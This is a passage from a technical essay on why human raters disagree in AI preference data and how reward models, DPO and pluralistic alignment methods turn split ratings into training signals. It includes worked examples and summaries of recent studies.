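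The 57% is a share of 44 cases that were all included because their scores conflicted, so it can't show how often people rate identical content the same way. It also depends partly on how the researchers classified the conflicts. They called a conflict a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference that someone might have about the exchange, and all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and other small talk ended up in that class. But a rater could have a constructed preference about a greeting, giving it 100 because nothing is wrong with it and later 10 because it contains nothing useful.

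Some of the repeat ratings may not have been made on separate occasions. One rater asked for a story about chicken and dumplings, got the same off-target cookbook advice twice, and scored it 100 and 50. People seldom make the same unusual request twice and get identical replies, so the two copies may have appeared close together, perhaps on one screen. If so, the gap shows how someone scores a duplicate and can't tell us whether their opinion lasts over time.

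The 19.9% figure has a different problem, which is that only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved identical answers. In the rest, the rater may have been reporting a real preference for one answer over the other. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, where the rate was 54.9% at the same similarity threshold and stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If unstable opinions caused most of these conflicts, closer matches should have produced fewer of them. The flat rate suggests that the check mostly picked up differences between answers.

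PluriHarms has no exact repeats, and the 35.7% rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of these pairs to get different scores. In one such pair, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A rater who sensibly scored the second prompt 20 points higher counted toward the 35.7%. When the researchers counted only large gaps between equivalent prompts and clear differences in the wrong direction, the rate fell to 11.6%.

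Some prompts treated as equivalent may not be. Raters scored one of the reactor prompts 15 points below the other on average, so many of them apparently saw a difference. By contrast, only 5% scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart.

### Why inconsistent raters looked more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't random scatter around a shared view, and that giving every rater equal weight favours permissive, unstable judgments.

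This part of the study compared how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across equally large random sets of prompts that person had rated. It didn't measure whether raters would score the same prompt the same way twice. A rater who gives similar scores to everything on a theme counts as consistent.

Two raters might score five requests about drugs, ranging from a question for a school essay to a request for help making them. A rater who dislikes the whole subject gives 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, while one who pays attention to the details gives 10, 15, 50, 90 and 95. Their averages are 86 and 52. The careful rater looks both less consistent and more lenient, even if both would give the same scores next month. Differences like this could produce the reported correlation between inconsistency and leniency without any noise,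 though it isn't clear how much of the correlation they explain.

A proper repeat test wouldn't show which group is right either, because raters can be consistently wrong, just as a bathroom scale can always read five kilos too heavy. Strict raters may recognise dangers that lenient ones miss, or they may be reacting to alarming words. Finding out would require evidence, beyond the ratings themselves, of how much harm the answers do.

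The effect on majority verdicts may also be smaller than reported. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that leaving out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11.3% and the two counts together would be 18.7%. The reported figure may therefore combine both comparisons, unless the analysis used fewer prompts. Leaving out a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts too, since so many of the prompts are borderline.

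### Planned repeat tests

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planning the repeats in advance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written using personal information about them and one written without it. Three days later, ten of these people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

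This is better evidence for noise than anything in PRISM or PluriHarms. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest. To repeat 68% of their choices, they need a fixed preference on only 36% of the pairs, because half of the other 64% will match by chance. Two such raters with the same fixed preferences would disagree on about 32% of pairs. That isn't far from the disagreement rates of 24% in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, although those datasets had more raters per pair and counted disagreements differently.

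Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and the raters may have changed some of their verdicts to "about the same". A person who needed an answer on Monday may also want something different from it on Thursday.

Other small tests found more stability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to judge how similar two answers were in form and in meaning. When they saw the pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, they gave exactly the same score for form in 18 of 24 cases and for meaning in 19 of 24. Yet different raters agreed less about meaning than about form. We would expect this if the extra disagreement about meaning came from lasting differences between people, though 24 judgments is very few. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled a stylistic habit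 in research papers, partly by whether it annoyed them. One gave the same label in 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other in 67 of 80.

Consistency also depends on the rater. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) had graders score the same answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The weighted Cohen's kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for the instructor and 0.57 for one undergraduate.

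When people change their answers, the changes can have a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels came in a similar order both times but started one step apart.

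### When a change of answer is only a close call

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger repeat test, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the details to make the repeats harder to notice, as in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study with up to ten sessions. Among the 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions, answers changed about 6% to 20% of the time. More than 1,400 people had taken part, so these 404 were probably among the more diligent.

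People changed their answers more often when a choice was harder for them, measured by how close the two options' scores were, or when they took more factors into account. Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are therefore not just random noise. The pattern is evidence against simple carelessness, which should produce slips on easy and hard questions alike. But it also fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice between two closely scored options is nearly a coin toss.

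A rational rater would also change answers more often on close calls. In the medicine example, the two answers are equally good when one in eight askers can't use the figure safely. A rater who puts that share at 12% should choose the direct answer, which is then worth 4.0 against 3.76 for the guarded one. If the rater's estimate rises to 13% a week later, the guarded answer is better, by 3.74 to 3.5. A change of one percentage point in the estimate has reversed the label, even though the two answers differ in value by only 0.24 each time.

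Some people's choices also changed in a steady direction. Two of the four groups that Keswani and colleagues identified relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. A developer would want to learn from the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

### Splitting a score into four parts

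Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from psychological testing that separates noise from lasting differences. In simplified form,

score = overall average + item part + rater part + rater-by-item part + momentary part.

The item part is what raters in general think of an answer, and the rater part is how generous or strict a person usually is. The rater-by-item part is a person's lasting reaction to a particular answer, after allowing for the other two. The momentary part is whatever changes between occasions, such as tiredness or distraction.

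Suppose the pharmacist and the former moderator each score the two medicine answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. These scores are made up.

| | Direct answer | Guarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 95, then 85 | 45, then 55 |
| Moderator | 35, then 45 | 65, then 55 |

The overall average is 60. The direct answer averages 65 and the guarded one 55, so the item part is 5 points up or down. The pharmacist averages 70 and the moderator 50, so the rater part is 10 points up or down. From these alone, we would expect the pharmacist to give the direct answer 60 + 5 + 10 = 75. The pharmacist's two scores for it average 90, so the rater-by-item part is 15 points. Those scores, 95 and 85, are each 5 points from their average, so the momentary part is 5 points up or down.

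The parts are the same size in the other three cells, but their signs differ. Squaring them gives variances of 25 for items, 100 for raters, 225 for rater-by-item and 25 for momentary changes, a total of 375. The rater-by-item part, which reflects raters' lasting reactions to particular answers, accounts for 60% of the variance, and the momentary changes, which are noise, account for less than 7%.

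Without the second session, we would estimate the pharmacist's extra liking for the direct answer at 20 points from the first four scores, but we couldn't tell how much of it would last. The rater part doesn't affect which answer someone prefers, because a generous rater adds the same amount to both. So when two people prefer different answers, the difference must come from the rater-by-item part or the momentary part.

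Repeating items doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with each repeat at least 20 items after the original and preferably in another session. In their example, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They say 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate a person's consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, someone who matches 68% of their earlier choices on average could easily match anywhere from half to almost 90%.

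### Raters who review their own labels

VariErr NLI includes one of the few suitable second rounds, an anonymous review. Its four raters first labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, they reviewed the labels and the reasons for them, including their own. A label counted as an error if the rater who had given it now rejected both it and the reason. If raters still accepted their own label when others disagreed with it, the disagreement probably wasn't a slip.

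In Chew and colleagues' analysis, a typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels. The rate varied a lot between raters but hardly at all between sentence pairs. Raters were much more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous pairs, partly because the researchers used the labels to identify those pairs. But their odds of rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on these pairs, so raters still stood by many of their minority labels.

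This is a lenient test of stability, because someone may find a two-month-old argument sensible and still choose a different label when starting afresh. Chew and colleagues also found that some raters were especially likely to accept certain people's labels, and took this as a sign of shared interpretations. But the 16 pairings in that analysis include each rater judging their own work, so part of the effect may come from people agreeing with themselves.

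Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for personal patterns in the same data. Any two of the four raters agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.41. One rater chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise each rater from their labels and explanations, after removing as much of the sentences' content as they could. It identified the right rater 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations.

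Averaging helps because the details of individual sentences tend to cancel out, while a person's habits remain. Momentary noise would cancel out too, so the raters do have stable patterns. However, some of these are only writing habits. Features of style, such as the length of an explanation or how often it uses words like "might", were enough on their own to identify the right rater about half the time. Someone can have a recognisable way of writing and still change their mind often. Differences in how raters used the labels are better evidence of lasting differences in judgment.

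### What a stable answer can't show

When two raters disagree and each gives the same verdict every time they are asked, noise is a poor explanation. The disagreement could come from a difference in beliefs, values or how they read the question. It could also come from a consistent mistake, since someone who has the rating scale backwards will make the same error on every item. All of these raters would score perfectly on a repeat test, and their differences would appear in the rater or rater-by-item component of the variance.

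So a company that kept only its most consistent raters could keep the one who misread the scale and lose one who saw merit in both answers. It could also lose someone who had learned something, since a well-founded change of mind looks like inconsistency on a repeat test. To tell a stable belief from a stable value, researchers have to change what raters know and see whose verdicts change, as in the experiments on raters' beliefs.

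## What a trained model learns from split ratings

Developers rarely find out why their raters disagreed before they train on the labels. The reward model must still give each answer a single score, so training resolves every split by some rule, even if nobody chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives that rule.

"Distributional Preference Learning" (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's verdict but is missing from the training data. This includes a rater's values, background hypotheses and reading of the instructions, as well as a passing mood. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the others, on average.

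### Why the scores follow a voting rule

Suppose training has given a score, s, to each of several answers to a prompt. At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the match with the labels. For each answer a, this condition works out as

Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)) = Σ P(a preferred to c), summed over every other answer c,

where σ is the Bradley–Terry formula for turning a score gap into a probability. The left side adds up how often the model expects a to win, and the right side adds up how often raters actually chose it. If a has a higher score than b, the model expects a to do better than b against every other answer, and to beat b more than half the time. The total for a is then higher on the left side, so it must be higher on the right side too. The scores therefore put the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

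The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to come up, and that the model can learn any score for any answer, so a real reward model will follow the rule only roughly.

With two answers, Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 1 unit of value, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. If we count each rater's less preferred answer as zero, A's average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B's is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher.

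Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine this happening to a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Their labels teach the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time but greatly harms poorer students, who become less likely to learn about the aid.

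Calling B the better answer assumes that a unit means the same for every rater, which the labels can't establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But even a developer who wanted the highest average value would have no reliable way to find it from anonymous comparisons, however many they collected. If the 60% preferred A by 5 units and the 40% preferred B by 1, the average would favour A, but the labels would be the same.

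Under mild conditions, the scores do rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's value. A rater's momentary distraction might add variation of this kind. The disagreement over the medicine question doesn't fit, because the pharmacist and the former moderator differed far more over the direct answer than over the guarded one.

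With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose the 60% rank a third answer, C, last, and the 40% rank it between B and A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B beats C every time and beats A 40% of the time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority could restore A's lead by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Borda count is well known for rewarding this sort of dishonesty.

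In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of comparisons matters on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each option, then varied how often each option came up for comparison. This changed the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136.

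### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer. It doesn't mean that the model has seen too few labels, so collecting more wouldn't necessarily narrow it.

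Researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on the combined data without labels showing which standard applied to each pair, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules.

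| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted distribution, which counts against answers that people dispute. Predicting a distribution didn't help by itself, and ranking by the mean made the model more vulnerable. The distributions still revealed the missing standard. The mean-and-variance model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, compared with 11% for helpfulness labels alone and 23% for harmlessness labels alone.

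This was a convenient test because the hidden context was a single switch between two known instructions. Disagreement between raters in ordinary preference data has many causes at once, and later work found it much harder to detect.

### Whether reward models notice a contested pair

Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also trained reward models on those datasets. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and tested the reward models on held-out pairs. For each pair, they looked at the probability the reward model gave to the answer it rated higher. They also asked an AI judge to compare the two answers, with the option of a tie. The table shows the results for MultiPref.

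| How raters had judged the pair | Reward model trained on majority labels | Reward model trained on every label | AI judge picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Most called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 43% |
| They disagreed | 0.80 | 0.66 | 74% |
| They clashed strongly | 0.82 | 0.69 | 76% |

The reward models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, after training on majority labels, their confidence was slightly lower on disputed pairs (0.72) than on agreed ones (0.75), which is the right direction.

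Training on every label lowered the model's confidence everywhere. A probability of 0.66 is sensible for a pair on which raters split two to one, but the model gave almost the same probability to pairs on which all raters agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to detect disputed pairs. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Treating a small score gap as the sign of a dispute scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The mean-and-variance method from 2023 scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy at predicting which answer raters preferred fell sharply, to 53% and 57% respectively.

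Unlike the older method, their version learned from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. It reached 0.62 and 0.58 while predicting preferences as well as a standard reward model. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 did best, at 0.65. These are real improvements, but a detector at this level would still get about one comparison in three wrong.

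AI judges were also decisive on pairs that raters disagreed about. When one answer in such a pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant.

An AI judge could lower a developer's score for following a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues used their best detector to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a test built from real conversations. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge always preferred the complying answer. A company that refused whenever some raters objected would lose marks on all 21.

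Having to name a winner can also make a near tie look like a clear preference. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted 212 of the answers in position A, 220 in B and 193 in C. Picking one winner for each request gave A 57 wins, B 36 and C 14. Tie-breaking may explain most of this gap, because if acceptances were random at the same overall rate and ties went to the first answer listed, the wins would be about 56, 31 and 19.

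### Reproducing the vote shares

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways a developer might want a model to reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable model can adopt a particular perspective on request, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, proposes representing split ratings with a set of weighted reward functions. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher, which the paper calls pairwise calibration. A developer can train a separate language model on each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

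The set can be small, because the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the set's vote shares and the raters'. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove functions with extreme views without losing much accuracy. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general unless P = NP, so they build an approximate set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, train the next on what the first got wrong, and adjust the weights after each addition.

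On four datasets, sets of two to four models often matched the vote shares better than any single model that always backs the majority. That baseline is easy to beat. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, always backing the majority gives a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The main advantage of a set is that each model in it represents one consistent point of view.

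The points of view a model learns from split ratings may not belong to any actual rater. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is the favourite of half the second group but of nobody in the first. No method can distinguish the two groups from pairwise vote shares without knowing who cast which vote.

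A cheaper approach is to train one AI judge to predict the vote share. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this even when each pair has only one label. The judge outputs a probability p that a rater will prefer answer B, and loses (p − y)² points, where y is 1 if the rater did and 0 otherwise. It loses the fewest points on average when p equals the true share of raters who prefer B. If that share is 60%, the judge loses an average of 0.24 points by outputting 0.6 and 0.4 points by outputting 1.

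With the same total number of labels, training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better results than training on 5,000 pairs with ten each, although the training methods also differed. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, the average squared error fell from 0.126 to 0.076. A typical miss was still about 28 percentage points, and rescaling the original model's probabilities alone had reduced the error to 0.084. The judge also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, giving the same verdict after a swap 89% of the time instead of 73%.

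The "raters" in this experiment were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters. Li and colleagues also tested the judge on human labels, but they scored it against the majority verdict of three experts, which it matched 73% of the time, so they haven't shown that it can predict how real people split. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) instead uses real data on people's values, with a known distribution of views for every question. It reports that few papers have tried to match a model's answers to such a distribution.

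### Separate rewards for different types of rater

If developers know who gave each label, they can learn what different people want before combining their preferences. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone judges answers by the same features but weights them differently. The model learns the features from all the labels together, so it needs fewer labels from each person to learn their weights. If there are too few labels per person even for that, it can group similar raters and learn one reward function per group, though this ignores differences within the group. To discourage strategic voting, Park and colleagues also design charges that make honest rating each rater's best strategy.

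Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem because it also follows Borda count. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but DPO favours medium ones, which no group strongly wants.

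They then ask what extra information would let a direct method find the answers with the highest average value. In the most generous case they consider, every type of user labels every pair once, and the pairs on which all types agree are enough. Suppose there are two equally common types, one preferring A by 1 unit and the other preferring B by 5, and each chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The first type chooses A 73% of the time, and the second only 0.7%. Both choose A about 0.5% of the time, and both choose B about 26.7% of the time. Dividing the first of these joint probabilities by the second gives e^−4, so B is ahead by 4 units in total.

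This works only because people sometimes choose the answer they like less. If both types of rater always chose their favourite, they would never agree, and the method would learn nothing from the pair. The method also treats consistency as a measure of how much people care, so a rater who consistently chose an answer they only mildly preferred would appear to have a strong preference.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, every direct method of this kind that reliably finds the best average must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They tested such a method on simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. The trained model's rankings matched the true average in 71.7% of cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To get enough agreement, they redrew the simulated labels until all three types matched, which would be expensive with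 human raters.

A developer who accepts an approximate answer needs much less information. If they know which labels came from the same person, they can estimate how often someone would repeat a choice and use that estimate to partially correct DPO. Alternatively, they can train a reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every label but requires more training and storage.

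Averaging can still serve a small group badly. An egalitarian rule, which Park and colleagues attribute to work by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead does the best it can for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons can't identify that group, because they reveal only differences in value between answers. In the first example, the majority values A at 1 and B at 0, and the minority values them at 0 and 5. Adding 10 to both of the minority's values leaves its choices unchanged but makes the majority worst off, so the rule picks A. Subtracting 10 instead makes the minority worst off, so the rule picks B. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs evidence beyond the labels about how well off each group is.

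### How the handling of disagreement changed a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling disagreement on real ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, many of them offensive. On a five-point scale, raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version.

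| How the researchers handled several ratings of one answer | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Used the average | 0.229 |
| Used the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers that all raters scored alike | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which like majority voting combines the ratings into a single value, did nearly as well as keeping them all. The result is therefore better evidence against using majority votes or requiring unanimity than for keeping every rating.

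The amount of data may also have mattered. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings in all, but raters agreed completely on only about 260 answers. The amount of data can't easily explain why averages worked better than single ratings, since both give one label per answer. An average may be a more accurate measure of how offensive an answer is, as we would expect if much of the disagreement were noise.

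Training on the full five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers reduced the ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones. The raters' gender had a smaller effect, with models trained on women's ratings scoring 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Women also disagreed a good deal among themselves, as did men.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and it agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50. More importantly, low toxicity is a different goal from reflecting what raters think. If many raters see nothing wrong with a rude answer, a model that reflected their views would be ruder. The experiment shows which data made models politer, but not which model best represented the raters.

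### When a preserved split preserves a mistake

All these methods take raters' preferences as given, even when those preferences rest on a mistaken belief. Suppose all the raters have the same values, but 60% share the pharmacist's belief that 5% of people asking about the medicine can't use the figure safely, and 40% share the moderator's belief that 25% can't. A pairwise-calibrated set would give 60% of its weight to the direct answer and 40% to the guarded one, and a well-trained AI judge would predict the same shares.

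Knowing exactly how much each group values each answer wouldn't help. By the two groups' own estimates, the direct answer is worth 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × (−2.5) = 3.5 on average, and the guarded one is worth 0.6 × 3.9 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 3.74, so averaging chooses the guarded answer. Protecting the worst-off group does too, if the groups' scores are comparable. But if only 2% of askers are at risk, both rules have chosen wrongly, because every rater who knew this would, by their own values, strongly prefer the direct answer. Borda count chooses the direct answer, which is right in this case but would be wrong if 30% of askers were at risk.

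If the 40% knew the correct figure and chose the guarded answer because they gave more weight to harm, a developer would have good reason to respect their view. To distinguish that case from a mistaken belief, the developer would have to learn what raters believe separately from what they value.

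## Combining ratings when raters differ in beliefs as well as values

A company that learns what its raters believe still has to decide how to combine those beliefs. Suppose ten raters split over the medicine question as before. They share the same values, but six think 5% of askers can't use the figure safely, and four think 25% can't. The direct answer wins the vote by six to four. If the company averages the ten beliefs first, it gets 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 25% = 13%. At that figure, the guarded answer wins because it scores 3.74 and the direct answer scores 3.5.

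Neither result deserves much confidence. The two answers tie when the share is 12.5%, so if the four had said 23% instead of 25%, the average would have been 12.2% and the direct answer would have won under both methods. The company would do better to measure the real share, perhaps by interviewing a sample of people who send this message. Once the raters know that share, all ten should choose the same answer.

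Suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the six are right and a 40% chance that the four are. Without more information, its best choice is the guarded answer, worth 3.74. If it measured the share first, it would give the direct answer at 5% (worth 7.5) and the guarded one at 25% (worth 3.5), for an average of 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.9. Knowing the share therefore adds 2.16 points per answer, nine times the 0.24-point difference between the two answers under the averaged belief.

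But a company can't measure everything, and its raters will often differ in values too.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even a unanimous vote may be unsafe to follow. Suppose a user asks about home birth, and the model can either describe frankly what it involves or decline to answer. Rater 1 would like more people to give birth at home and is 80% sure that the frank answer will encourage readers. Rater 2 would like fewer and is 80% sure that it will put them off. Declining is worth zero to both, and the other values, again made up, are as follows.

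| | Frank answer encourages readers | Frank answer puts readers off |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +2 | −3 |
| Rater 2 | −3 | +2 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Each rater expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = +1 from the frank answer, so both choose it. Yet whichever of them is right about readers, one will gain 2 and the other will lose 3. If the two raters' units are comparable, the company can tell that the total will be −1 without knowing how readers react.

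The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin named this problem spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice but their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs and values. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike their country's old way of life and expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end it. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the neighbour's businesses to take so little interest in their country that the bridge will only make life a bit more convenient.

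Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, the economists' rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Anyone who decides for a group needs a reason, and Mongin argues that a preference alone isn't one. The reason has to come from people's own reasons, which conflict in the bridge example. So the shared preference gives an outside funder no reason for or against building the bridge. Mongin assumes that everyone involved is perfectly rational, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being foolish.

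Mongin applies the same reasoning where nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the first effect and "sentimentalists" want the second, but each group puts up with the effect it doesn't want, so both support the bridge. Mongin again gives their agreement no weight, which seems too strict for ratings. If one rater accepts a long, warm answer for its warmth and another accepts it for its length, they have found a compromise, and neither will later discover a mistake. I agree with Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), who in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* accept trades between people with different tastes, because "tastes cannot be wrong", but point out that when people trade because of incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken.

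Under a proposed extra test, a unanimous preference passes only if some single belief, held by everyone, could justify the choice for each person. The home-birth answer fails because rater 1 would need to think it more than 60% likely that the answer encourages readers, and rater 2 would need to think it less than 40% likely. If two raters choose the direct medicine answer because they put the share of unsafe askers at 5% and 10%, their choice passes, since either figure would justify it for both.

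A preference dataset would record the home-birth pair as a clear win for the frank answer. Developers who filter out disputed pairs would keep it, and a reward model would learn it with confidence. Nobody can tell from the labels how often this happens. Mongin shows that such cases exist among the possible choices for any two people who differ in their beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, but not how often they arise in practice. Spurious unanimity is probably rare for recipes and code, where raters want similar results, and more likely for politics or medicine.

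### Why separate averages can overrule everyone

The company might try to avoid the problem by averaging beliefs and values separately, then choosing the answer with the highest expected value. For the home-birth question, equal weights give a 50% chance that the frank answer encourages readers, and the raters' values average −0.5 whether or not it does. The company would therefore decline to answer, although both raters wanted it to.

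A little algebra shows why this can happen. Let w be the weight on rater 1's beliefs and v the weight on rater 1's values, with the remainder going to rater 2. Write E(1, 2) for an answer's expected value according to rater 1's beliefs and rater 2's values, and so on. The group's expected value is then

wv E(1, 1) + w(1 − v) E(1, 2) + (1 − w)v E(2, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − v) E(2, 2).

Rater 1's preference depends only on E(1, 1) and rater 2's only on E(2, 2). The two middle terms mix one rater's beliefs with the other's values, a combination that nobody holds. In the example, each rater's own term is +1 and each mixed term is −2, which gives the average of −0.5. To guarantee that it never overrules a unanimous preference, whatever the options, the company has to remove the mixed terms. That requires w(1 − v) = 0 and (1 − w)v = 0, so w and v must both be 1 or both be 0, which means that one rater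 decides everything.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* that a procedure for combining beliefs can meet four conditions only if it copies one person's beliefs. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. The group must adopt any belief that all members share, and it must never choose one option when every member, given their own beliefs and values, would prefer another.

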